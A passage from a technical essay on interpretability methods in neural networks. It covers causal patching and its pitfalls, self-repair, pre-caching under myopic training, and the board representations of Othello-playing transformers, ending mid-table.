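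The reply also challenges the check in the table's third row. When Wu and colleagues remove the unread part of the h₃ direction in the toy network, the patched output falls from 5 to 1.8, so the check would reject the neuron that carries the answer. They get 1.8 because they don't rescale the shortened direction to length one. The usual definition of a patch requires this rescaling, which brings the output back to 5. But the diagonal also gives 5, so the check can't distinguish the diagonal from h₃ in this network. In GPT-2, comparing the direction with the whole MLP is more informative.

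### Activations that never occur naturally

The patched point (3, 2) isn't on the line of points (x, 0) that ordinary inputs produce. The proof about unrestricted maps also uses points outside the natural range, since it sends each new combination of coordinates to activations that no input produces. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary swaps often produce such points too. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre. Enough swaps will produce a point outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes, which already contains every combination of its points' coordinates.

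One study measured how far each patched vector was from its natural counterpart. It also computed the earth mover's distance, the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. For three common methods, including Boundless DAS, the patched activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from each other.

A patch that creates activations unlike those on natural inputs does no harm if later weights ignore the difference, or if only the sign of a value matters and the sign stays the same. But such a patch can also produce the predicted answer through a neuron that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small network that assigns an input to class A when the sum of three neurons is above zero. The third neuron is zero on every natural input. They added the average difference between the two classes to inputs from class B. The network then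 answered A, as expected if that difference captures what separates the classes, but for one of the two class-B inputs the whole effect came from the third neuron.

A patch may also look harmless in one context and change the answer in another. In an extension of this network, the same patched activations produced A when a separate context value was below 0.75 and a third answer, C, when it was above. Without the patch, the network produced C only when the context value exceeded 1.

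To keep patched activations closer to natural ones, they added a penalty to the DAS loss:

$$L = L_{\text{DAS}} + \varepsilon\left(\tfrac12\lVert\hat h - h^*\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\hat h, h^*)\right)$$

Here ĥ is the patched vector, and h\* is the average vector over natural inputs whose variables have the values that the swap should produce. In the adder, if we swap in an a + b of 6 while c is 3, h\* would average over inputs such as (2, 4, 3) and (1, 5, 3). With a small ε, the penalty reduced divergence in a 7-billion-parameter language model without lowering IIA.

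On a synthetic task, the rotation was trained using only a version of the penalty that covers the directions carrying the variables. This reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 with the usual DAS loss to 0.007, and the rotation worked better on classes left out of its training. Less divergence makes a hidden pathway less likely but doesn't rule one out.

### Repairs and copies

An experimenter can also miss an intermediate result that the network uses. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and measured how much each later layer then added to the score of the model's preferred word.

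Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer add more to the score of the model's preferred word. Late MLPs, which normally lower that score, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the loss, so ablating a middle layer that contributed 10 points would lower the score by only about 3. The ablation replaced the layer's activity with activity from other prompts, as an interchange intervention does, so the same compensation could weaken the effect of an interchange intervention.

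Researchers don't know why networks do this. An earlier explanation was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without it. They speculate that gradient descent sometimes breaks parts of a network during training, which would favour networks that can cope with the damage.

Compensation also occurs at the finer scale of individual attention heads, several of which work in parallel in each attention layer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested individual heads in a model with a billion parameters and found that the model partly made up for the loss of many heads in later layers. In GPT-2 small, *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced 39% of the repair to two heads that normally suppress the copying of a name. Ablating the three heads that copy the name weakens this suppression,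 so part of the repair comes from reduced suppression rather than a spare copy of the lost signal.

Even without repair, duplicates can hide a result. Say the earlier adder averaged ten copies of a + b instead of two, and rounded its answer to a whole number. When all ten copies hold 3, copying a 6 into one of them would raise the average by only 0.3, and rounding would remove the change. Every neuron would get an IIA of zero on this swap.

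Wu and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. Using DAS, they located the order of the names in the attention output of layer 8 with an IIA of about 48%. The IIA was 0% for each head on its own and below 20% even for the two most important heads together.

### Codes that a rotation can't separate

A network could also store two results in one neuron, for example as

$$h = 10(a+b) + c$$

Suppose a network that adds three digits a, b and c stores 10(a + b) + c in a single neuron. Later neurons with suitable thresholds could separate the units digit, c, from a + b. The neuron holds 33 on the base input 1, 2, 3 and 67 on the source input 2, 4, 7. To change only a + b, we would have to set the neuron to 63, which would give the output 9. But a single neuron has only one dimension, so DAS can't use a rotation to separate a + b from c and can only copy the whole 67. The output is then 13,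 and we would wrongly conclude that the neuron holds the full sum or all three digits.

A map that splits a number into its units digit and the rest would find a + b. But a search that allows enough non-linear maps will also "find" variables that the network doesn't use. This is the dilemma in the title of the paper by Sutter and colleagues, who know of no principled way to choose how complex the map should be. In their network that compared pairs of objects, rotations may have missed a non-linear code in the third layer, or the flexible map may have compensated for a missing variable, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

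### Several circuits in one network

Even when every measurement is accurate, more than one explanation may fit. Take a network that should answer "true" when exactly one of two inputs p and q is 1, a function called XOR. It has four hidden neurons and answers "true" when ½h₁ + ½h₂ + ½h₃ − h₄ is above ¼:

| p, q | h₁ = max(0, p − q) | h₂ = max(0, q − p) | h₃ = p + q | h₄ = max(0, p + q − 1) | Weighted sum |
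|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If we delete h₃ and h₄, the sums become 0, ½, ½ and 0, and all four answers are still right. Deleting h₁ and h₂ instead gives the same sums. Neurons h₁ and h₂ check for "p but not q" and "q but not p", while h₃ and h₄ count the ones and correct the count when both inputs are 1. The two circuits share no neurons and use different intermediate results. Of the 15 groups of neurons we could keep, six give the right answer for every input.

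Swap tests on the full network don't support either circuit alone. If the network relied only on the first pair, copying h₁ from the source 0, 0 into the run on the base 1, 0 would change the answer to "false". The answer stays "true" because the other pair still gives ½. Copying in h₃ doesn't change the answer either. The network runs both circuits at once, so an experimenter who stopped at the first one that worked would report only that one.

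*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) looked for this ambiguity in a small network trained to compute XOR. It ran every possible circuit as a separate network, and also searched for combinations of logic gates among the neurons. Neither approach produced a unique explanation, and the count left out gates spread over several neurons. A later section describes a counting network that fits two algorithms.

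### Controls for a claim of use

No single control catches all of these errors, so a claim that a network uses an intermediate result should come with several:

- *Random networks.* Run the same search on an untrained network with the same design. If it scores about as well, the search is doing the work.
- *Random directions.* Swap the same number of randomly chosen dimensions. This gives a baseline, as random removals did in Elazar and colleagues' ablations of BERT.
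- *Held-out interventions.* Test on swaps that the search hasn't seen, including new values such as new names. Wu and colleagues criticise an experiment on factual recall that learned a direction from one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only insert the source's answer.
- *Limits on the map.* Say which maps the search allowed, and report scores for simpler and more complex ones. It also helps to try a rival algorithm, because a map flexible enough to fit both says little about either.
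- *Whole sites.* Patch the whole component as well as the chosen direction. If only the direction has an effect, it may run through a dormant pathway.
- *Divergence.* Report how far the patched activations are from natural ones, apart from differences that later weights ignore, and repeat the test in different contexts.
- *Copies and repair.* Before concluding that a network doesn't use a result, patch all suspected copies together. Then repeat the patch while holding later layers at their values from the untouched run, to see whether they were compensating. In a very small network, check every circuit.

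## Costly results computed early for later use

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) trained small transformers on a task they designed so that storing a result early should work much better than recomputing it at each later position. The economic hypothesis should hold for this task if it holds at all.

### A task that rewards early work

At each of 64 positions, the network receives a random number x, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a switch z, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The target at position n is

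$$y_n = z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n$$

When the switch is off, the network only has to repeat the current number. When it is on, the network has to add up the sines of the ten previous numbers, each multiplied by 10. The network never needs the sine of the current number for the current answer, but may need it at any of the next ten positions.

The transformers had two layers, each with a two-head attention step followed by an MLP with 512 neurons. Wu and colleagues describe two ways such a network could produce the sum. A shorter sum, over only the two previous numbers, makes them easier to compare. If these numbers are 0.1 and 0.3 and the switch is on at position 3, the target is sin(1) + sin(3) = 0.84 + 0.14 = 0.98.

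| Step | Store early | Brute force |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, MLP | Computes 0.84 at position 1 and 0.14 at position 2 | Nothing |
| Layer 2, attention at position 3 | Averages the two sines, giving 0.49 | Fetches 0.1 and 0.3 |
| Layer 2, MLP at position 3 | Doubles the average, giving 0.98 | Computes both sines and adds them, giving 0.98 |

In the store-early algorithm, an MLP computes only one sine at a time, and attention adds the results. In the full task, the brute-force MLP has to compute ten sines at once, and up to ten later positions recompute the same sine.

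### Training without a signal from the future

Gradient descent can produce a sine at a position that has no use for it because the loss covers all positions, and attention makes later answers depend on earlier activations. Write θᵢ for the weights as the network uses them at position i, and ℓⱼ for the expected loss at position j. All the θᵢ are really the same weights θ, so the gradient of the total loss is

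$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = \sum_{i}\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

The terms with j = i improve the answer at position i, where the computation happens, while the terms with j > i change that computation to improve later answers. *Myopic training* leaves out the j > i terms. When a position attends to earlier ones, it reads a copy of their activations that sends no gradient back. The weights that read this copy still receive a gradient, so a myopic network can learn to use whatever is already at earlier positions, but it isn't trained to put anything there for later use.

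A myopic solution is a set of weights θ̃ that is best for the present answers when those same weights have produced the past activations:

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i}\ell_i(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta,\theta)$$

The *myopia gap* is the difference between the lowest loss that any myopic solution achieves and the lowest loss that any weights achieve. With M for the set of myopic solutions,

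$$\text{gap} = \min_{\tilde\theta\in M}\ell(\tilde\theta) - \min_{\theta}\ell(\theta)$$

A large gap means that good performance depends on pre-caching. If the gap is close to zero, the features that help at the current position are also good enough for later ones. Wu and colleagues call these features *breadcrumbs*. The sine task has no useful breadcrumbs because the sum excludes the current number. If the sum included it, a myopic network could learn sin(10x) for immediate use, and later positions could reuse it.

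In practice, an experimenter trains one network each way and compares the losses. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic gradient descent reaches a myopic solution, but the proof assumes that the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum, which isn't true of transformers. The measured difference is therefore only an estimate of the gap, and it also includes any difference in how well the two kinds of training work.

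### What the networks learned

Each network was trained on 30 million sequences. The losses below are divided by p because the sum is needed at only a fraction p of positions. A model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26 on this scale.

| p | Chance that none of the next ten positions needs a sine | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
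| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The myopic networks hardly learned the sum, but the ordinary ones learned it well even at p = 0.01, where about nine out of ten stored sines go unused. Their loss was higher than at p = 1, perhaps because they saw a hundredth as many sums in training.

The loss doesn't penalise computing something that is rarely needed, and the first MLP has almost nothing else to compute, because repeating the current number is trivial. So the experiment at p = 0.01 shows that rare use is enough for the network to store a result when storing it takes no capacity from other computation. It doesn't show what a network would do if 512 neurons were too few for everything it had to compute.

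Wu and colleagues then probed the ordinary networks for the sines. Before the first layer, the activations at position n correlated with x but not with sin(10x). After the first layer, they correlated with the sine of the current number but not with the earlier sines. After the second layer, they also correlated with the earlier sines, all along the same direction, as would be expected if that direction holds the sum.

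The first layer, rather than the probe, must have computed the sine. The correlation between x and sin(10x) is below 10⁻²⁰, so a linear probe can't get the sine from the raw number. The second-layer result is less informative, because the sum would be there even if the network had used brute force.

The evidence that later positions read the sine is strong but circumstantial, because probes can't show use and Wu and colleagues didn't patch any activations in these networks. The probes find the sine one layer before the sum, and a myopically trained network, which has no training incentive to compute the sine early, fails. But the raw number is still in the residual stream alongside the sine, and the second layer could in principle be using that instead.

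A patch could show whether later positions read the stored sine or recompute it. In the short example, the patch would change the stored sine at position 1 from 0.84 to 0.91, the value for an input of 0.2, and leave the raw 0.1 unchanged. The answer at position 3 should rise from 0.98 to 1.05 if that position reads the stored sine, and stay at 0.98 if it recomputes the sine from the raw number. In the full task, if later positions read the stored sine, one such patch should shift the answer at every position among the next ten whose switch is on.

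### Neurons or attention

Wu and colleagues expect brute force to do much worse with the same number of parameters, because a single layer would have to compute a non-linear function of ten variables. They cite a general bound on the error of MLPs that gets exponentially worse as the number of variables grows. But this is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that a network must do badly. It also doesn't take into account that this target is a sum of ten functions of one variable each, so an MLP needs only about ten times as many neurons as for one sine.

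A rough calculation suggests that 512 neurons would be enough. Between −3 and 3, where nearly all the inputs lie, sin(10x) goes through about nine and a half waves. The neurons in these networks replace negative values with zero, so each can add one bend to a line. Dividing 512 neurons among ten inputs gives 51 bends per input, or about five per wave. Joining evenly spaced points on the curve with straight lines gives a mean squared error of about 0.008 per sine, and a loss of about 0.04 for the sum of ten. That loss is higher than most of the store-early networks reached, but about 25 times lower than that of the myopic ones. The calculation doesn't show whether gradient descent would find such a solution.

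Brute force has another problem, because the calculation assumes that the ten numbers reach the MLP separately, but an attention head returns a weighted average. If the two previous numbers are 0.1 and 0.3, their plain average is 0.2 and the target is 0.98. If they are both 0.2, the average is the same but the target is 1.82. No MLP can compute both targets from the same average, however many neurons it has. The two heads could fetch two numbers separately, but there aren't enough heads to do this for ten.

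Brute force isn't strictly impossible. The first layer could write each number along a direction that depends on the number's position, so that averaging doesn't mix the numbers up. The attention weights also depend on the inputs and could carry some of the information. But writing the numbers along separate directions is itself preparation for later positions, which myopic training doesn't reward. A myopic network may therefore fail even if it could easily compute ten sines in one layer.

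Storing the sines early avoids the transfer problem, since the second layer needs only the average of the ten sines. On this reading, the sine is worth computing early mainly because it has to come before the averaging, rather than because of the number of neurons it takes. The function |x| would be a good comparison. It takes only two neurons, so brute force would need about twenty for ten inputs, but averaging the raw numbers would lose just as much information. If networks also computed |x| early, a shortage of neurons couldn't be the reason.

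A result on another task supports the same conclusion. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) report that two-layer myopic networks can't learn a task whose intermediate feature is whether the preceding token was an "A". This feature is about as easy to compute as any, but a second attention step depends on it.

Wu and colleagues could have tested this with their own task, whose definition allows any number of sines at any frequency. They set both to 10 in every experiment, so they never varied the difficulty of the function. Replacing sin(10x) with sin(x) would make each function much easier to compute, but attention would still have to move ten numbers. Using one sin(10x) term instead of ten would keep the function hard while letting a single head move the only number needed. Comparing the two versions would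 show whether the limit that matters is the difficulty of the function or the amount attention has to move. The comparison would require more than probes, because x and sin(x) have a correlation of 0.92, so a probe could appear to find sin(x) in a network that never computed it.

### Multiplication

Multiplication comes closer to covering a range of difficulties. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the GPT-2 small architecture, starting from random weights, to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. They wrote the numbers with the units digit first and padded them with zeros to a fixed length. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was correct.

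| Digits in the two numbers | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 8 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 and 5 | 100% | 70% |
| 4 and 8 | 99% | 26% |
| 8 and 8 | 0% | 0% |

The two networks perform equally well on the easier products, but a gap appears and widens as the products get longer, until both networks fail. This is what we would expect if pre-caching mattered more for harder computations. But longer products also have more steps, more digits to keep track of and longer answers in which to make a mistake, so the gap may not be due only to the difficulty of individual steps. Nobody looked for particular intermediate results in these networks, so we don't know which results the ordinary network computed early, or whether they were the hard ones.

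Because the numbers are written backwards, the padding zeros come after the digits. Predicting another zero takes little computation, so an ordinary network could use those positions to work on the product. Wu and colleagues trained networks on numbers with up to five digits, padded to either five or ten places. With the longer padding, the ordinary network improved, reaching 99% accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers, while the myopic network fell from 39% to 5%. They explain the drop by saying that the myopic network's training did not reward computing anything useful at the zeros, and that the extra positions made it harder for attention to find the right digits.

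Extra positions can provide room for computation that the final positions lack. This fits an explanation based on scarce resources, though the scarce resource here may be the number of layers at each position rather than the number of neurons.

### Ordinary text

Breadcrumbs are far more common in language than in the sine task. After "the capital of", for example, a representation of the topic helps predict the next word and many later ones. To measure the gap on ordinary text, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 small from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words).

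| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Myopic, but reading the ordinary model's past activations | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic model's loss is 0.12 higher than the ordinary model's. Access to earlier positions lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model gets 94% of that improvement without being trained to compute anything for later tokens. The myopic model does better near the start of a text, where there is little earlier text to use and all of its computation can go toward predicting the next token. It falls behind as the text gets longer.

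The third row shows how much preparing for later positions worsens the ordinary model's current predictions. A second network is trained only to predict the next token, using past activations from the frozen ordinary model. Its loss is only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so the preparation does very little harm.

Wu and colleagues made the same comparison on Pythia, a family of language models, at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap grew with size, and they conclude that pre-caching becomes more important in larger models. This evidence is weaker than the GPT-2 result. Training the larger models from scratch would have required too much data, so all the Pythia runs started from released models that had already had ordinary training. The myopic versions therefore began with any pre-cached features in place and then lost the training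 signal that supported them. The gap may grow because larger models have more such features, or because they need longer to adjust than 10 million short sequences allow.

Breadcrumbs complicate the economic hypothesis at any scale. A later position may read a feature that would have taken many layers to recompute, but if the network would have computed that feature for the current prediction anyway, the saving doesn't explain why it did. The next section covers later work that has tried to separate these training signals feature by feature.

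### The missing experiment

A search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that varies only how much computation it takes to recompute a result and tests by intervention whether the network stores it. Several studies include parts of such a test.

Two papers intervene on intermediate results without changing how hard they are to compute. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) trained a transformer to extract a digit of a number in a given base. The intermediate quantities from a textbook method were easy to decode, but they weren't the main causal intermediates on the routes the study tested. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) replaced intermediate values in a language model's written working and found that the final results usually changed to match. It also examines how the complexity of the steps affects performance. But the model doesn't have to keep these values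 in its activations, because they are already written down.

Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, asked the language model Qwen2.5-7B to solve problems such as a = 1 + b, b = 2 + 3 by giving a directly, without writing down b. Merin then replaced all of the model's activity on one problem with its activity on another, at every layer of the five positions between the equation for b and the token before the answer. The answer changed to the one expected if b were stored there in only 0.2–0.3% of pairs. Replacing the activity at the token of one of the digits changed the answer in 88–90%. A probe could still read b at the last token of the prompt with an accuracy of up to 0.58, although the answer didn't depend on it there.

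So, as the economic hypothesis predicts, the model doesn't carry this very easy sum past its equation on its own. It may carry a weak form of the final answer, since the same replacement produced the other problem's answer in 8% of pairs whose answers differed. Merin didn't test whether the model would begin to store the sum if it were harder. In all five small transformers trained from scratch, an unwritten value did affect the answer eight tokens later. Those networks differ from Qwen in size, training and task, so the difference in results can't be attributed to how much computation the values require.

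*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026), a preprint by a single author at the company Pine AI, comes closest to comparing costs. In the basic setup, a language model reads a rule (for example, that customers may cancel an order only if its status is "pending") and an order's status, then decides whether to allow the cancellation. After the model had read everything, Li replaced the vectors that attention reads from the status with those for a different status, and left the later tokens unchanged. The decision hardly changed. On a scale where 0 is the old decision and 1 is the new one, the result was −0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B, and the highest value reported for other model families was 0.14. When Li recomputed everything after the status, the result was 1.

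The later tokens could have held a copy of the status instead of a conclusion. To check this, Li kept the status the same and changed one word of the rule to reverse the correct decision. Copying over the activity at the later tokens transferred the whole reversed decision, while copying the activity at the changed word transferred none of it. The eight most influential later positions accounted for 74–79% of the effect, and eight random ones for at most 3.5%. These models had evidently computed the conclusion while processing the input, and they used it later without retrieving the status again.

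Li found an exception: when the question only asked the model to repeat the status almost word for word, the decision depended partly on the status itself. Copying an answer differs from deriving one in more than the amount of computation, because the source already contains what a stored conclusion would contain. The exception therefore doesn't clearly support the economic hypothesis, in which the model stores a conclusion that takes some derivation and goes back to the source when there is nothing to derive.

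The results of Li and of Merin also don't follow an obvious order of difficulty. Checking whether "shipped" is the same as "pending" doesn't look harder than adding 2 and 3, yet models stored the result of the comparison and Qwen didn't carry the sum. The two studies used different models, prompts and interventions, and neither measured how many layers or neurons its intermediate result requires.

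## Which training signals create a stored feature

Comparing myopic with ordinary training shows how much a whole network depends on preparing results for later positions, but not why a particular feature appears at a particular position. To explain that, Rofin and colleagues split the training signal into three parts and trace each part's effect on single features. One part, which they call *circuit sharing*, is unrelated to later use. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a feature it learns to compute at positions where it is useful will also appear at positions where it isn't.

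### Three paths to the same weights

Take the residual stream at position i after layer k and call it r. Let L_j be the loss at position j. Rofin and colleagues calculate the gradient of each loss twice, once as usual and once treating r as a constant, so that no gradient passes through it. They mark the second version "sg", for stop-gradient. Subtracting it from the usual gradient leaves only what passed through r:

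$$\nabla L_{\text{direct}} = \nabla L_i - \nabla L_i^{\text{sg}}$$

$$\nabla L_{\text{pre-cached}} = \sum_{j>i}\left(\nabla L_j - \nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}\right)$$

$$\nabla L_{\text{shared}} = \sum_{j}\nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}$$

The direct part of the gradient comes from the prediction at position i, the pre-cached part from later predictions that depend on r, and the shared part from every path that bypasses r. The three parts sum to the whole gradient because the stop-gradient terms cancel.

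A miniature network has one path of each kind. Its first layer multiplies the input at every position by the same weight w, so r₂ = wx₂ and r₃ = wx₃. The output at position 2 is ar₂. The output at position 3 is r₃ + br₂, where b is the strength of the attention from position 3 to position 2. Write g₂ and g₃ for how fast each position's loss changes with its output. Leaving out position 1, the gradient for w splits like this from the point of view of position 2:

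$$\underbrace{g_2\,a\,x_2}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{g_3\,b\,x_2}_{\text{pre-cached}} + \underbrace{g_3\,x_3}_{\text{shared}}$$

The direct path runs from the loss at position 2 through r₂ to w. The pre-cached path runs from the loss at position 3 back through attention to r₂, then to w. The shared path runs from the loss at position 3 through r₃ to w, without passing through position 2. Position 2 uses the same w, so this path also changes r₂. Training therefore still changes r₂ when a and b are both zero and nothing reads it.

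The shared part can include pre-caching at other positions. For example, if we add a position 4 that attends to position 3, the gradient from position 4 through r₃ trains the network to prepare something at position 3. This is pre-caching for position 3, but it counts as shared when we study position 2. This will matter for the Othello results.

### Removing a path, and measuring one

Myopic training removes the pre-cached part. To block circuit sharing, Rofin and colleagues use *untied* training, with one set of weights for the positions before a chosen point and another for the rest. The second set can still use the activations that the first produced, and gradients from later losses still reach the first set. If training is both untied and myopic, nothing after the dividing point affects the first set of weights, so any feature at the early positions either helps with early predictions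 or is there by accident.

Ablations like these change the whole training run. To see how a feature arose in an ordinary run, Rofin and colleagues train the network twice. After the first run they fit a linear probe for the feature, which gives a direction v. They then repeat the run from the same random start, with the same data in the same order, and at each step measure how far the feature is from its final value:

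$$R(\theta) = \tfrac12\left(v\cdot r_\theta - v\cdot r_{\theta^*}\right)^2$$

Here θ stands for the current weights and θ\* for the final ones. The *influence* of a part G of the gradient is

$$I(G) = \nabla_\theta R\cdot G$$

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a part with positive influence moves the feature closer to its final value. Suppose the feature ends at 1.0 and is now at 0.2. A step that raises it by 0.1 lowers R by about 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. If the shared part contributed 0.07 of the rise, the pre-cached part 0.05 and the direct part −0.02, their shares of the drop are 0.056, 0.04 and −0.016. Added up over all steps, these shares approximately account for the feature's whole development. The networks train with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that averages recent gradients and rescales each weight's step. Rofin and colleagues therefore keep a separate average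 for each part and rescale all three identically, so they still add up to the actual step.

Influence is measured in a run where all three parts are present and affect one another. For example, once later positions start to read a feature, the pre-cached gradient for it can grow. The network may still need a part whose total influence is small, so influence and ablation can give different results.

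### Two small tasks

In the *Majority* task, the network receives ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, followed by ten copies of the most frequent one. In a shorter version that starts with A, B, A, C, A, the answer would be A. One attention head that averages all the tokens is enough to solve this task. In *Conditioned Majority*, the answer is the token that most often comes right after an A. In A, B, C, A, B, A, C, the tokens after an A are B, B and C, so the answer is B. The natural solution uses the first attention layer to mark each token that follows an A, and the second to collect the marked tokens.

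Rofin and colleagues followed one feature in each task: the most frequent token so far, and whether the preceding token is an A. Neither can improve predictions during the random first half. They trained two-layer networks from ten random starts in each of four ways and measured accuracy on the first answer token:

| Task | Ordinary | Untied | Myopic | Myopic and untied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
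| Conditioned Majority | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Networks can't learn Conditioned Majority without pre-caching. The 0.76 accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because ties are common and a blind guess would be right about half the time. Circuit sharing doesn't help the myopic networks, because knowing that the preceding token was an A is almost never useful for predicting the next token. Majority doesn't need pre-caching, because a network can count the raw tokens directly at the positions where it gives the answer.

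In first-layer probes, both features were weakest in the networks that were myopic and untied. Restoring either pre-caching or circuit sharing made them easier to detect. The features were still detectable in the myopic, untied networks, which is unsurprising because even untrained attention mixes information from earlier tokens.

The influence totals for Majority are consistent with this. The feature came mostly from the shared part in the first half, and this reversed at the tenth token, where the network first has to give the answer. The totals for Conditioned Majority are harder to interpret. Pre-caching accounted for the feature in the untied networks, but the ordinary networks showed no clear pattern, even though removing pre-caching made the task unlearnable. Rofin and colleagues suspect that shared gradients from the second half led the ordinary networks to a less robust shortcut.

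Majority shows why the presence of a feature is poor evidence for the economic hypothesis. At position 5, the network has computed the most frequent token so far. The current prediction doesn't use this result, and later positions can do the same count with one attention head, so storing it would save almost nothing. The feature is present because the weights that count at position 10 also run at position 5, and the loss doesn't penalise the extra copies. Suppressing the count at early positions would take extra computation, because the network would have to detect that it was still in the first half.

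A researcher who uses only a probe could mistake the early count for a stored result. A researcher who also measures influence can test the hypothesis by making a feature harder to compute and checking whether more of its influence then comes through pre-caching.

### The case for a board state in Othello

Othello is a longer test because the intermediate result, the current board, is large and takes many steps to derive. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves depend on the current board, and a disc may have changed colour many times since it was placed.

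A program would update the board after every move, up to 60 times. A transformer with eight layers can't make 60 sequential updates at one position, so it has to build on results from earlier positions or use a method that takes fewer steps. If networks store results that take many steps to compute, they should store the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained such a transformer on 20 million random legal games. Its input was only the list of squares played, without the board or the rules. On new games, its top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained network. When they removed all training games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the error rose only to 0.02%, so the network can't have memorised whole games.

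A small non-linear probe could read the state of each square (black, white or empty) with 1.7% error at the best layer. On the same layer of an untrained network, the error was 26.2%. Linear probes never got below 20% error.

To test whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues changed its activations by gradient descent until the probe's prediction for one square changed. They then compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's N highest-ranked moves. Each illegal move in the network's list counts as one error, as does each legal move missing from it. If an edit should replace one legal move with another and the network's list doesn't change, that counts as two errors.

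Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler code in the same network. It represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Working out black or white from this also requires knowing whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't combine the two. For "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe was right 99.6% of the time at the best layer, compared with 75% for black, white and empty. They could then edit the board by adding a single vector to the residual stream at each layer:

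$$x' = x + \alpha\, v_{\text{mine}}$$

where α sets the size of the edit.

| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors after it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, boards that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Gradient descent, boards that it can't reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Vector, change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Vector, erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Vector, undo a flip made by the latest move | 1.69 | 0.49 |
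| Vector, change a disc's owner after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |

These edits meet the stricter standard for causal use because the network's moves change to ones that are correct for the altered board. Success on unreachable boards is especially good evidence, since the network can't have seen any game that leads to them.

Li and colleagues found that when they edited a square in one layer, the next layer restored its old colour. To change the final answer, they had to repeat the edit in every layer from the fourth to the last. Later layers evidently derive parts of the board again, or recover them from information that the edit left intact. All the tests scored only the next move, so they show that the network uses a board at the current position, but not whether it stores that board for later positions. The most important open question for the economic hypothesis is whether the network at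 position 30 reads the board it worked out at position 29 or derives a new one from the list of moves.

Whether a square is empty is much easier to compute than who owns it, because the network only has to check whether the square appears in the list of moves. After the first attention step, a probe already distinguished empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy. The network uses this result too, and erasing a disc was the most successful edit in the table. Each position probably looks up the occupied squares in the input, as the hypothesis predicts for something so easy to recompute.

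Towards the end of a game, the network seems able to find legal moves without first computing the board. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer where the probes had all 64 squares right with the first layer where the network's own output weights gave the right legal moves. From about move 30, the moves were often right at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. This was true even when only the squares that make the moves legal had to be right. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. But changing a disc's owner still changed the predicted moves in these positions, so the network appears to use the board and also to have a partial shortcut that skips it.

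### Tests of the board's consistency

A model can predict legal moves without representing the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are tall, a model that ignores the game and picks a column at random will nearly always make a legal move. With 1,000 rows, its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions.

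Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at longer continuations. If two openings lead to the same board, the network should allow the same continuations after both (*compression*). If they lead to different boards, it should recognise continuations that are legal after one but not the other (*distinction*). For distinction, precision is the share of the differences the network finds that are real, and recall is the share of the real differences it finds. The researchers also replaced some of the network's moves with other legal ones ("detours") and counted how many games stayed legal to the end.

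They ran the tests on the network trained on random games and on a second network that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games:

| Network | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall | Legal games with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
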